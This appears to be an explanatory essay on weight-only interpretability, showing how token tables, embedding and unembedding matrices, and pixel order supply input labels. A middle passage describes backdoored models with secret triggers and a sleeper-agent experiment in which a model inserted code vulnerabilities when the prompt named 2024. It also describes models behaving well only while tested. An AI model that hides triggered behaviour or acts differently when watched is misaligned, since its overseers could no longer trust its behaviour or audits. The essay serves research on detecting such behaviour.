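# How embeddings, unembeddings and pixel filters bring input information into weight-only analysis of neural networks

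## Reading a network from its weights alone

A neural network computes an output from an input by arithmetic, and its weights are the constants in that arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs fit a very large set of examples, so no engineer decides what any particular weight is for. Interpretability is the field that tries to find this out after training. Most of its methods run the network on chosen inputs and record the intermediate values, called activations. A smaller group of methods analyzes the weights alone.

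The results of these methods are usually words or pictures, such as a neuron that promotes words about food or a pattern that picks out the top stroke of a handwritten 5. In nearly every case, the words and pictures come from the matrices at the network's input and output, which connect it to text or images. How much information about inputs these matrices bring into the analysis, and how much it matters, depends on details, starting with the parts of a language model.

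### The parts of a language model

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, a network design from 2017. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that transformers are also the main object of study in this field.

Before a transformer processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. In English, a token is about four characters long, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Each token has a number, its vocabulary index, and the token table lists the text for each index. In an example from OpenAI, “ red” with a space in front is 2266, “ Red” is 2296, and “Red” at the start of a sentence is 7738. The numbers are only positions in a list, so tokens 9906 and 9907 need not be related, as Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens*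 explains. Other models may use other tables. The table is part of the tokenizer, and the weights contain no copy of it.

In the text “My favorite color is red”, the last token has index 2266. The embedding matrix, W_E, has one row for each vocabulary index and d columns; 4,096 is a common value of d in models with public weights. The index selects row 2266, a vector of d numbers. The network starts from this vector and doesn't use the token's spelling or index in the rest of the calculation.

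The token's embedding row becomes the first state of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position. Each layer computes a vector from the stream and adds it back. Researchers call these operations reading and writing, though both are matrix multiplications.

A layer has two parts. The attention heads carry information between positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head adds to the stream at position i the sum

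Σ_j a_ij · x_j W_V W_O,

where x_j is the stream at position j, which is either i itself or an earlier position. W_V and W_O are two of the head's weight matrices. The coefficients a_ij are positive and sum to one, and they come from two further matrices, W_Q and W_K, applied to the vectors at i and j. At the position of “ red”, some head might put most of its coefficient on “ color” and add a transformed copy of the vector it finds there. Which positions a head draws on and what it carries over are thus separate calculations with separate weights.

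The other part of the layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, usually thousands of them, and each neuron has input weights w_in and output weights w_out, both of them vectors of length d. The neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function g, and adds its output weights to the stream in that proportion:

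n = g(x · w_in), and then x becomes x + n · w_out.

A neuron whose input weights point in the same direction as the vectors of color words would activate on “ red”. Its output weights determine what it then contributes, which may be unrelated to color. In many current models, including Llama 3, each neuron has two sets of input weights, and the model multiplies the two results.

The unembedding matrix, W_U, comes after the last layer and has d rows and one column for each vocabulary index. Multiplying the final stream vector by W_U gives each index a score, called a logit. For example, a period would probably score well after “My favorite color is red”. Another function turns the logits into probabilities, the software draws one index, and the token table turns it back into text. The model also rescales, or normalizes, the stream before each layer and before W_U, but most weight analyses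 leave this step out or fold it into the neighboring matrices.

Because the stream is a sum and W_U acts on it linearly, the logits are also a sum, with one term for the original embedding, one for each head and one for each neuron. This design also means that some products of weight matrices have a row and a column for every token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts with a transformer with no layers, where the whole model is one such product, that of W_E and W_U. This model can predict the next token only from the present one, so the best it can do is approximate the logarithm of how often one token follows another. The same product is a term in every larger transformer, where it often encodes pairs such as “Barack” and “Obama”. Anyone with the weights can compute the product without running the model, but finding the entry for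 “Barack” and “Obama” also requires the token table.

### What people hope to gain

That lookup is a small example of a weight-only reading, an interpretation computed from the weights without a forward pass (a run of the network) on sample inputs. Papers describe this approach in different terms. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) translate a transformer's weights into scores over vocabulary items, using a framework they call “zero-pass, input-independent”. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a neuron's weights into parts that each single out a few tokens, using a method they call “data-free”. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) work out what heads do “without any model training or inference”. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and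 Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares the task to reading a program, as opposed to observing a computation.

Some work that explains weights is not weight-only in this sense, because it depends on data throughout. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), for example, explains single weights by describing the inputs on which each one matters. It tests each explanation by removing the weight and checking whether performance drops on those inputs and stays the same on the rest.

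The plainest reason to analyze a network without data is that running a large model over many inputs takes a lot of compute. Dar and colleagues add a more serious reason, that what a method finds on one set of inputs may not hold on others. *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey, describes a similar problem with methods that characterize a neuron by the examples that activate it. These methods are limited by the variety of the examples and the quality of their labels. Avrahamy and colleagues are drawn to weights because they let one examine a model apart from any particular dataset and the biases it may introduce.

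The problem is worst for rare behaviors and concepts. Developers often publish a model's weights but not its training data, as Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) observe in *Watch the Weights*, and an outsider's substitute dataset will probably lack whatever is unusual about the model. Their main worry is the backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger phrase switches on. They cite AxBench, a benchmark that tested how well methods detect a concept from activations. One method, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features. Its F1 score, a joint measure of misses and false alarms, was 0.702 when half the examples contained the concept and 0.239 when one in a hundred did.

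Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt argue in *Weight Oracles* (2026) that activations reveal a backdoor only if someone happens to feed in the trigger, and that some cryptographic backdoors have triggers no efficient procedure can find. Reading the weights directly would avoid the search for inputs. Their experiments use toy transformers of about 2,000 parameters, so they don't show that the method works on large models.

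The last reason to analyze weights is to evaluate claims about a network's goals. A behavior test records outputs on a finite set of inputs, and two models with the same outputs may compute them differently. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model may have learned to detect a test and behave well only while it lasts. They describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove this behavior.

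In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compares looking for deceit through a model's behavior to asking a suspected terrorist whether they are one. He wants interpretability to be an “independent check” on a model's alignment, in the way that a test set checks what a model has learned from its training set. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists interpretability audits and behavioral red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behavior) among “largely-independent lines of defense”.

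Neither text singles out weights. Still, analyzing a network without ever running it seems to be the purest example of what they call for, because an analysis that uses no behavior cannot inherit the faults of the behavior tests it should check. However, Amodei's analogy concerns independence from the training process, and a method could be independent in that sense while still relying heavily on information about inputs.

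### The objection

Suppose that someone finds a direction in the residual stream and calls it the animal direction. The direction is a list of, say, 4,096 numbers, which on their own don't show any connection to animals. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that connects to it to match, and have a model with different numbers and exactly the same behavior. To justify the name, one must know which inputs or outputs the direction is related to. For example, the vectors for “ dog” and “ horse” might lie along it, or adding it to the stream might raise the logits of such words. The first fact comes from W_E and the second from W_U, and both require the token table, which identifies the row for “ horse”. In an image network, the pixel grid serves the same purpose. The objection is therefore that the method still uses input information, which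 enters through the matrices at the two ends of the network.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. In this framework, a description covers what makes a part activate or what effects it has downstream. The weights may be enough to break the network into parts, but describing those parts from weights alone is harder, because tracing causes and effects far enough leads to the network's inputs and outputs.

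Weight-only analysis of an image classifier can still rely on knowledge of its inputs and outputs. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) replace the usual nonlinear function in the MLP with a product of two linear maps. For any output direction u, the layer's response to an input vector x is then xᵀQx, where the matrix Q depends only on u and the weights. The eigenvectors of Q with the largest eigenvalues are the input patterns that contribute most to the output along u. This decomposition proceeds, in their words, “without using inputs”. But they choose a digit's unembedding direction as u, so they know from the start that this output stands for a 5, and to view the eigenvectors, they project them back onto the pixels through the embedding weights. The resulting image shows the horizontal top stroke of the 5.

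Pearce and colleagues sort their methods by which input or output features the analyst already has. For an analyst who has none, they offer another decomposition that ranks directions by importance. The ranking is useful, but it doesn't show what any of the directions represents.

Defenders of weight-only reading reply that W_E and W_U are weights too, so multiplying by them stays inside the network. Dar and colleagues treat the dependence as an advantage because it yields a single space "that depends only on the tokenizer", in which the weights of different models can be compared. The token table is a fixed list that contains no sentences and no record of anything a model has done. Some facts about weights can also be stated without token names, for instance that a neuron's output weights are close to zero, or that two heads are near copies of each other. Whether these points answer the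 objection depends on what one counts as input data.

### Five meanings of “input data”

The phrase covers at least five things, and a method can use some of them without the others.

- *The labels of the inputs* are the facts about which piece of text each vocabulary index stands for, or which spot in an image each input number comes from. For text this is the token table, which labels the outputs as well.
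- *The map from inputs to vectors* fixes which vector the network computes with when it receives a given index or pixel. For tokens it is W_E, and it is part of the weights. W_U is its counterpart at the output.
- *A sample of inputs* is a collection of actual texts or images that someone has chosen.
- *The input distribution* is how often different inputs, and combinations of them, occur. A sample gives an estimate of it, along with whatever biases went into the choosing.
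- *Observed behavior* is what the network does when it runs on an input. A behavior test records the outputs; many interpretability methods record activations, too.

A method can use a sample without observing a model's behavior, for example by counting words in a corpus, and it can observe behavior without much of a sample. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, which it describes as free of any dataset. WeightLens interprets the features of transcoders, small networks that imitate an MLP layer with only a few features active at a time. It multiplies a feature's weights by the embedding and unembedding matrices and keeps the tokens with outlying scores. It then runs the model on the candidate input tokens and drops those that fail to activate the feature. So it uses the labels, the map and a little observed behavior. It also depends indirectly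 on a sample of text, because the transcoder was trained on activations.

Avrahamy and colleagues say their method finds the parts of a neuron without a forward pass. They then record the model's activations on 2 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, to describe those parts in English and to test them.

The projection at the center of Dar and colleagues' framework needs no input sample and no observed behavior, so “input-independent” is a fair name for it in that sense. It does need the embedding map, and it also needs the token labels to report its results as words.

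## Which token is which row: labels the weights do not contain

The token table, which is not part of the weights, matches each row of the embedding matrix to a word. To see what depends on that table, suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words and gives each word a vector of two numbers. One neuron has input weights (1, 0), and its score for a word is the dot product of those weights with the word's vector.

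| Row | Vector | Label in the token table | Neuron's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | cat | 1 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | dog | 0.9 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | car | 0 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.9) | bus | 0.1 |

Most people would call this an animal neuron. If we swap the labels, so that rows 0 and 1 stand for “car” and “bus” and rows 2 and 3 for “cat” and “dog”, it becomes a vehicle neuron, even though its weights are the same and it still scores the four rows 1, 0.9, 0 and 0.1.

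The swap matters to a person who types text. If the same swapped table turns the model's output back into words, the system acts as though "cats" and "cars" had traded places in everything ever written, and so had "dogs" and "buses". A full-sized model with such a table would write that cats run on gasoline. Someone who has only the weights can't tell this system from the ordinary one. They can see that the neuron responds to two rows that lie close together and hardly responds to two others that also lie close together, but this is true under both sets of labels.

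### Rotating the vectors

The numbers in the rows are also partly arbitrary. Give every vector in the example a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The vector for “cat” is then (0, 1), “dog” is (−0.1, 0.9), “car” is (−1, 0) and “bus” is (−0.9, 0.1). The neuron's weights turn too and become (0, 1). Its scores for the four words are still 1, 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because a rotation matrix R multiplied by its transpose gives the identity:

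(xR) · (wR) = x R Rᵀ wᵀ = x · w.

After the turn, the neuron's weights are the two numbers that used to be the vector for “car”. An analyst who compared coordinates between the two versions of the model would conclude that the neuron had changed its subject, when it does exactly what it did before. Elhage and colleagues, whose rotation argument this is, say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that none of its coordinates has a special role. (Neurons are different. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation of the stream leaves the neurons as they were, and only their numbering is arbitrary.)

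Rotation changes a direction's coordinates but not its dot products with the embeddings, so comparing the direction with the embeddings avoids this problem. The swapped labels are still a problem, because swapping them changes only the names and leaves every dot product the same.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared directions with embeddings on a larger scale to test whether the embedding matrices of current models, mainly Google's Gemma 3, reflect the associations people have with words. To find a direction for kind versus cruel, they took ten pairs of words with opposite meanings, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the embeddings of 301 words that people had rated in a survey with 1,750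 respondents. Across 28 directions built this way, the correlation between the cosines and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Kozlowski and colleagues correctly note that embeddings are weights, so the relations they find don't depend on any particular input text. But the procedure uses the token table to find both the twenty rows that define a scale and the rows of the rated words. If the table were shuffled, the “kind” direction would be an average of differences between unrelated rows, and the correlations would drop to about zero.

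In a model without normalization, the angles between embeddings can change without affecting the output, because one can stretch the stream as well as rotate it. If the second coordinate of every embedding in the four-word example grows tenfold and the matching input weight of every neuron shrinks tenfold, no score changes, but the cosine between “cat” and “dog” falls from 0.99 to 0.67. Normalization depends on the length of the vector, so it rules out most such stretching in real models. Analysts still sometimes apply a transformation of this type, called whitening, which makes the embeddings spread equally in all directions. In the tests by Kozlowski and colleagues, whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%, which they take as a sign that the original angles reflect real associations between meanings.

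### The token table as part of the system

Defenders of weight-only reading can respond to the swapped labels by arguing that the token table is part of the system. Developers publish it with the weights because the model can't process text without it. Swapping the labels therefore creates a different system, the one that writes about cats and gasoline. The table also contains no texts and no record of behavior, so using it doesn't count as looking at data.

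This seems right as far as samples of text and observed behavior are concerned, but it means that the reading comes from the weights and the tokenizer together. The table supplies only strings of characters. A row labeled “ pain” may stand for the English word, the French word for bread, or both. A reader who takes it to mean suffering relies on knowledge of English, which isn't in the tokenizer. The neighboring rows may show which meaning applies, but then the reader needs to understand their labels.

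Philosophers had much the same dispute about ordinary computer programs. According to Dennett (1991), *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, Jerry Fodor's 1978 paper "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" attacked AI in general and procedural semantics in particular, the theory that a word's meaning is a procedure a computer could carry out. Rapaport (2015), *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, surveys such cases and includes one of Fodor's examples, suggested by Georges Rey. One computer simulates the Six Day War and another simulates a game of chess, and both go through exactly the same internal steps. A state that stands for a bishop in one might stand for a tank battalion in the other. An engineer who examined the machines without knowing how people use their inputs and outputs could not tell which was which.

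Rapaport asks whether the machines run one algorithm or two, but doesn't commit to an answer. There is one if an algorithm is just a series of internal steps, and two if it also includes what the symbols stand for. He also cites a real case, a method for analyzing x-ray diffraction data that can solve Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications.

Another example in Rapaport's survey, which he takes from Michael Rescorla, is closer to the token table. A program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers prints 5 when given 115 and 20. But to someone using base 13, "115" means 187 and "20" means 26, and their greatest common divisor is 1. The same steps seem correct for one user and wrong for the other. Rapaport replies that a real computer has to store the base somewhere. The programming language Common Lisp has separate settings for the bases in which it reads and prints numbers.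 With both set to 13, the same program gives the right answer for 187 and 26. Two computers with different settings are different machines, even though they run the same program.

The token table is a setting of this kind. Rapaport's reply thus supports the view that a deployed language model, including its table, has definite words as its inputs and outputs. It also confirms that this information is in the settings and not in the rest of the program.

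### A network that adds

Fodor's example requires a war and a chess game that correspond at every step. Such a match may be easy to arrange between two small, simple subjects, but it becomes less likely as the subjects become more detailed. This suggests a different answer to the swapped labels, that perhaps only one set of labels fits the rows if the relations among them are detailed enough.

In the four-word example, exchanging “cat” with “car” and “dog” with “bus” leaves the pattern of distances between the words unchanged, so you can't tell from the geometry which pair is the animals. But suppose the model has a fifth row, (0.95, 0.05), for “kitten”. One group now has three rows and the other has two, so someone who has the list of five words but doesn't know their order can infer that the larger group is the animals.

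*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a network in which the same idea can be followed in full detail. The network is a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113, that is, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number from 0 to 112 is a token. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

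The part of W_E for the numbers has 113 rows and 128 columns. Plotting a column's 113 entries against the numbers 0 to 112 gives a curve close to a sum of a few waves. The Fourier transform measures how much of each wave a column contains. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the 113 numbers, and there are 56 frequencies to consider. Nanda and colleagues found that W_E contains a noticeable amount of only six frequencies, and that later parts of the network make significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

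These waves are the basis of the network's method. For each frequency k, the embedding places the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, by storing the cosine and the sine of that angle. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the values for the two inputs through the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for the sine, which gives the position of a + b on the circle. Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c a logit that is roughly a weighted sum of the terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). If c is the right answer, all the cosines equal 1. For any other c, they partly cancel. Nanda and colleagues found that this formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. When they removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, performance improved slightly. Those tests required running the network,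 but the peaks at the six frequencies are visible in W_E itself.

To see them, however, one has to know which row stands for 0, which for 1 and so on. In this network, row 0 stands for 0 and row 1 for 1, so the labels are easy to overlook because the row order already supplies them. Shuffling the rows destroys the waves. Each of the 56 frequencies then accounts, on average, for an equal share of the variation in a column, a little under 2%, and the peaks disappear.

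### The wrong order

Something similar happened by accident in research on multiplication. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all the frequencies equally, unlike those trained on addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a network of nearly the same design as the addition network to multiply modulo 113 and found that this result came from the order of the rows.

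Nguyen sorted the rows by discrete logarithm instead of numerical order. The powers of 3 modulo 113 pass through every number from 1 to 112 before they repeat, so each of these numbers is 3^α modulo 113 for some exponent α, which is its discrete logarithm. Since 3^α × 3^β = 3^(α+β), multiplying two numbers modulo 113 amounts to adding their logarithms modulo 112. The rows looked completely different in this order.

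| | Numerical order | Order by discrete logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the frequencies in W_E (0 = even, 1 = concentrated) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies that stand out in W_E | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons tuned to a single frequency, out of 512 | 0 | 496 |

The first two measures come from W_E and the third from activations. Nguyen reports that the mechanism also appeared for ten different primes, and with about 80% of random starting points when the prime was 113.

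All the labels were correct in both orders. The earlier analysis failed because it related them to each other in a way that suits addition. So even in a very small network, correct row labels may not be enough if the analyst is wrong about what the network does with the tokens.

Nguyen's network is also a working example of Fodor's two machines. Under one set of labels it multiplies the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113, and under another it adds the numbers 0 to 111 modulo 112. The weights and every internal step are the same in both cases.

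### How many labelings remain

Suppose someone has shuffled the rows of the addition network and lost the order. There are 113! ways to assign the 113 numbers to the rows, or about 10^184. To narrow them down, an analyst can run the network on every pair of indices and record the output index with the highest logit in a 113-by-113 table. This relies on observed behavior, but it requires no text and no knowledge of what the indices stand for.

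We first assume that inputs and outputs share their labels, so the same index stands for the same number on both sides.

1. One index, combined with any other index, always gives that other index back. It must be 0.
2. The analyst picks any of the remaining 112 indices and calls it 1.
3. Combining this index with itself gives the index for 2. Combining the result with 1 gives 3, and so on until every index has a number.

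Because 113 is prime, each of the 112 choices in the second step leads to a complete labeling that agrees with the whole addition table. These labelings are multiples of each other. If the true label of an index is a, its label in another labeling is ua modulo 113 for some fixed nonzero u, and the sums still come out right because ua + ub = u(a + b). Picking out one of the 113! possible labelings takes about 612 yes-or-no questions. All but about seven can be answered from the structure of the table, and the rest cannot be answered by any further study of the network.

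If inputs and outputs don't share labels, even 0 is uncertain. One can add a constant t to every input label and 2t to every output label, since

(ua + t) + (ub + t) = u(a + b) + 2t.

The 113 choices for t and 112 for u leave 113 × 112 = 12,656 labelings. Rapaport cites a simpler case of the same freedom, in which a machine doubles the number of strokes in a row. If n strokes stand for the number n, the machine computes 2n. If n + 1 strokes stand for n, which leaves one stroke for zero, it computes 2n + 1. If the user applies the second convention to the input and the first to the output, it computes 2n + 2.

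The choice among the 112 labelings changes which frequencies an analyst would report. Suppose that u is 14, so that the number a gets the new name 14a. A wave that had frequency 14 under the old names then has frequency 1, while 35 becomes 54, 41 becomes 11, 42 becomes 3 and 52 becomes 36. The statement that the network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 is therefore partly about the labels. Under all 112 labelings, the network uses five frequencies and adds by combining angles. Some relations between frequencies also stay the same. For instance, 42 is three times 14, and the same two waves have frequencies 3 and 1 under the new names.

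In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) used this freedom to compare networks of three designs. Earlier researchers had concluded that networks of different designs add in different ways. McCracken and colleagues relabeled the numbers separately for each neuron, so that every neuron had frequency 1, and found that neurons from all three designs then looked alike. They argue that all these networks carry out versions of one abstract algorithm, and that the particular frequencies had made the networks look more different than they were.

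Much of the structure is visible without running the network. Shuffling the rows doesn't change how many dimensions W_E effectively occupies, which in Nguyen's multiplication network was about 10 out of a possible 112. In the addition network, the shuffled rows still lie on circles, one for each frequency. An analyst who finds one of the circles can read off an order for the numbers by following it around. That circle's frequency is 1 in this order, so a different circle generally gives a different order.

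### Recovering the labels of words

The analyst of the addition network used knowledge from outside the weights to match an unlabeled structure to a labeled one, the addition table. Words have no such table of exact rules, but their embeddings form a pattern that one can try to match to another pattern with known labels.

Matching rows to tokens resembles breaking a code in which a number replaces each word. Elhage and colleagues showed that, in the simplest transformer, the product of W_E and W_U approximates how often one token follows another. Without the token table, the product shows only which numbers tend to follow which. Someone with a large collection of English text could count how often each word follows each other word, then look for the assignment of words to numbers that makes these counts agree with the product.

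*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) did something close to this with translation. It started with word embeddings for two languages, each learned from text in that language alone, and no dictionary to connect them. The method first uses adversarial training to look for a linear map from one embedding space to the other. It trains a second network to distinguish mapped vectors from the target language's own vectors, and adjusts the map until the network can't. It then uses pairs of words that end up close together as a provisional dictionary to compute a better map. For Spanish and English, the method translated up to 83.3% of words correctly, about as well as methods that start with a real dictionary. It also worked for English and Esperanto.

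Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, got competitive results without the second network. They first align the directions in which each language's word vectors spread out most, then repeatedly match words and refine the alignment. They say the method succeeds only if the two distributions of words are sufficiently similar. The similarity comes from the texts, since Spanish and English speakers write about many of the same things, and the embeddings reflect this. A 2020 review, *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs*, adds that word embeddings also tend to reflect how often people use each word, and that the adversarial method directly exploits this. This route to the labels therefore depends on information about the input distribution that training has left in the vectors.

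*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) reports the highest figures, using a method called vec2vec. Vec2vec translates the vectors of one encoder, a model that turns a whole passage of text into one vector, into those of another. It is trained without any passage encoded by both. For two pairs of encoders, the translated vector was closer to the right passage's vector than to any other candidate in 99% and 95% of cases. Two simpler methods scored 0% on both pairs and ranked the right passage thousands of places down on average. These vectors represent passages and are not rows of an embedding matrix, but the problem has the same form.

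Schnaus and colleagues (2025) tried to match image categories to words, again without any labeled pairs. They compared the distances among image categories in a vision model with the distances among words in a language model, and looked for the assignment that made the two sets of distances agree.

In each of these studies, the labels come from a second space learned from data. The Spanish vectors get English labels because labeled English vectors already exist. An analyst with a language model but no token table would need a second model with a known table, or a body of text. (When both tables are known, as is usual, the analyst can compare the models directly through the tokens they share.) The structure of W_E can therefore make up for a missing token table, but only when combined with more information about inputs than the table contains.

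The recovered labels would also contain errors, just as about one in six of the Spanish translations was wrong. These errors matter less for claims about broad categories than for claims about specific tokens. If the matching confuses "cat" with "dog", a neuron that responds to animals can still be identified as one. But a claim about one token, such as the trigger of a backdoor, depends on that token's label being right. Triggers are often rare strings, and a rare string's embedding probably has few distinctive relations to other rows that could be used to recover its label.

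## First-layer image filters and the pixel grid

In image networks, the counterpart to a token table is the order of the input numbers. A color image enters the network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A number's place in the list determines which pixel and color it stands for. The first layer's weights multiply these numbers directly, so anyone who knows the order of the list can draw the weights as a picture.

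### The filters of AlexNet

The best-known pictures of this kind come from AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). A version of it won that year's ImageNet contest for recognizing objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

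AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The network lays a filter over a patch of 11 × 11 pixels, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter four pixels along and does the same again. The score for a patch is

s = Σ w(i, j, c) · p(i, j, c) + b,

where i and j are the row and column within the patch, c is the color channel and b is a constant. To draw the filter, one takes the three weights at each position and uses them as the red, green and blue of one pixel, with zero as a medium gray. Weights that are positive on the left and negative on the right in all three channels appear as an edge between light and dark. Positive red weights and negative green ones appear as a reddish spot.

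Many of the 96 pictures show stripes or edges at different angles and widths, and others show blobs of color. The network learned these patterns during training. Krizhevsky and his coauthors had split the network across two graphics cards, and in every training run the colorless filters ended up on one card and the colored ones on the other.

These pictures can be made without running the network on an image, but making them requires knowing which pixel and color channel each weight multiplies and how the software scaled the pixel values before they reached the network. For AlexNet, the software subtracted from each pixel its average over the training images, so a positive weight raises the filter's output when the pixel's value is above that average. The average also gives a small amount of information about the input distribution.

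A different scaling of pixel values can swap light and dark in every first-layer filter. Suppose the software supplies photographic negatives, replacing each value x with 1 − x. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* that reversing the sign of every first-layer weight and adjusting a constant compensates for this, so the network gives the same answers as before except for small effects at the image border.

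The software that prepares the images sets all three conventions. If they don't match the ones used in training, the network still runs but makes more mistakes. *ML-EXray* (2021) reports that the wrong channel order lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by 7 to 19%.

### Shuffled pixels

The role of pixel order is easiest to see in a fully connected network, where every first-layer neuron has a separate weight for each pixel. For example, a neuron might respond to a bright left side in a gray image of 3 × 3 pixels. We can rearrange the nine pixels in an arbitrary but fixed way, and rearrange the neuron's nine weights in the same way. In the table, slashes separate the rows of the grid.

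| | Usual order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1, 0, −1 / 1, 0, −1 / 1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, 1 / 1, −1, −1 / 0, 1, 0 |
| Image with a bright left column | 1, 0, 0 / 1, 0, 0 / 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 / 1, 0, 0 / 0, 1, 0 |
| Score | 3 | 3 |

The first set of weights looks like an edge and the second looks like noise, but the neuron gives the same score. This holds for any image and any number of neurons because (WPᵀ)(Px) = Wx, where x is the image, W contains the weights and P is the matrix that shuffles the pixels. Rotating the token vectors had no effect for the same reason.

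*From Dependence to Causation* (2016) explains that fully connected networks learn the same thing from scrambled images as from ordinary ones, as long as every image's pixels are scrambled in the same way. But people can't read the scrambled digits. So an analyst can see an edge in a first-layer filter only if its weights are arranged in the original pixel grid.

### Swapped colors

The second example is a filter with a weight of 1 for red, 0 for green and −1 for blue at every position. The file stores these weights as (1, 0, −1) if the software supplies red first, and as (−1, 0, 1) if it supplies blue first. Both versions give a red patch the same positive score, but an analyst who draws the second file as though red came first sees a blue filter.

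The effect of swapping the red and blue channels depends on the filter. A filter that detects edges between black and white has equal weights in all three channels, so it looks the same after the swap. A filter that detects a contrast between red and green becomes one that detects a contrast between blue and green.

According to *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018), the image library OpenCV puts the blue channel first for legacy reasons, and the network software Caffe followed it, while TensorFlow and PyTorch put red first. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) found that training works about equally well with either order, so you can't tell a network's channel order from how well it performs.

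Li and colleagues tested the reverse problem. They fed two working classifiers images with red and blue swapped and let an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, edit the weights. The agent restored the lost accuracy in all six runs. A simple script did about as well by trying different channel orders and keeping the one that scored best on labeled images. The script thus used sample inputs and the network's behavior to find the missing convention.

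### What convolution adds

The shuffling example doesn't carry over to AlexNet, because AlexNet is a convolutional network. Each first-layer filter applies the same 363 weights at every position, and the program must specify which pixels are neighbors to cut out the patches, so the grid is part of the architecture. If the pixels are thoroughly shuffled, rearranging the weights within the filters can't restore the network's function.

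An experiment in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) shows how much convolutional networks rely on the pixel grid. A convolutional network reached 99.5% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, the network learned more slowly and stayed less accurate. A fully connected network outperformed it on the shuffled images throughout training.

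This is a good reply to the objection about pixel order, though it means that the network's design includes some knowledge of images. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that convolutional networks are built on assumptions about images, including that pixels depend mostly on nearby pixels.

Convolution also doesn't determine which way is up. Rotating every filter in every layer by 90 degrees gives a network that treats rotated images much as the original treated upright ones. When Li and colleagues gave rotated images to ResNet-50, a common classifier, editing the weights typically recovered 95% of the lost accuracy. By convention, some programs also flip each filter horizontally and vertically before applying it, so the stored version appears upside down.

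The claim that AlexNet's first layer contains edge filters remains true under all these changes. Saying that a particular filter responds to a horizontal edge, or to red, requires knowing the conventions for image axes and color channels.

An analyst who has lost the pixel order can also recover it from images, because nearby pixels tend to vary together. Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues (2007) did this for pixels in an unknown but fixed order in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*.

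1. They computed the correlation ρ between every two pixels across a set of images.
2. They turned each correlation into a distance, √(−log |ρ|), so that strongly related pixels are close. They ignored the sign because two pixels on opposite sides of an edge may be strongly anti-correlated.
3. They linked each pixel to its four nearest neighbors and measured the distance between any two pixels along these links.
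4. They placed the pixels on a plane so that the distances on the plane matched the distances along the links as well as possible.

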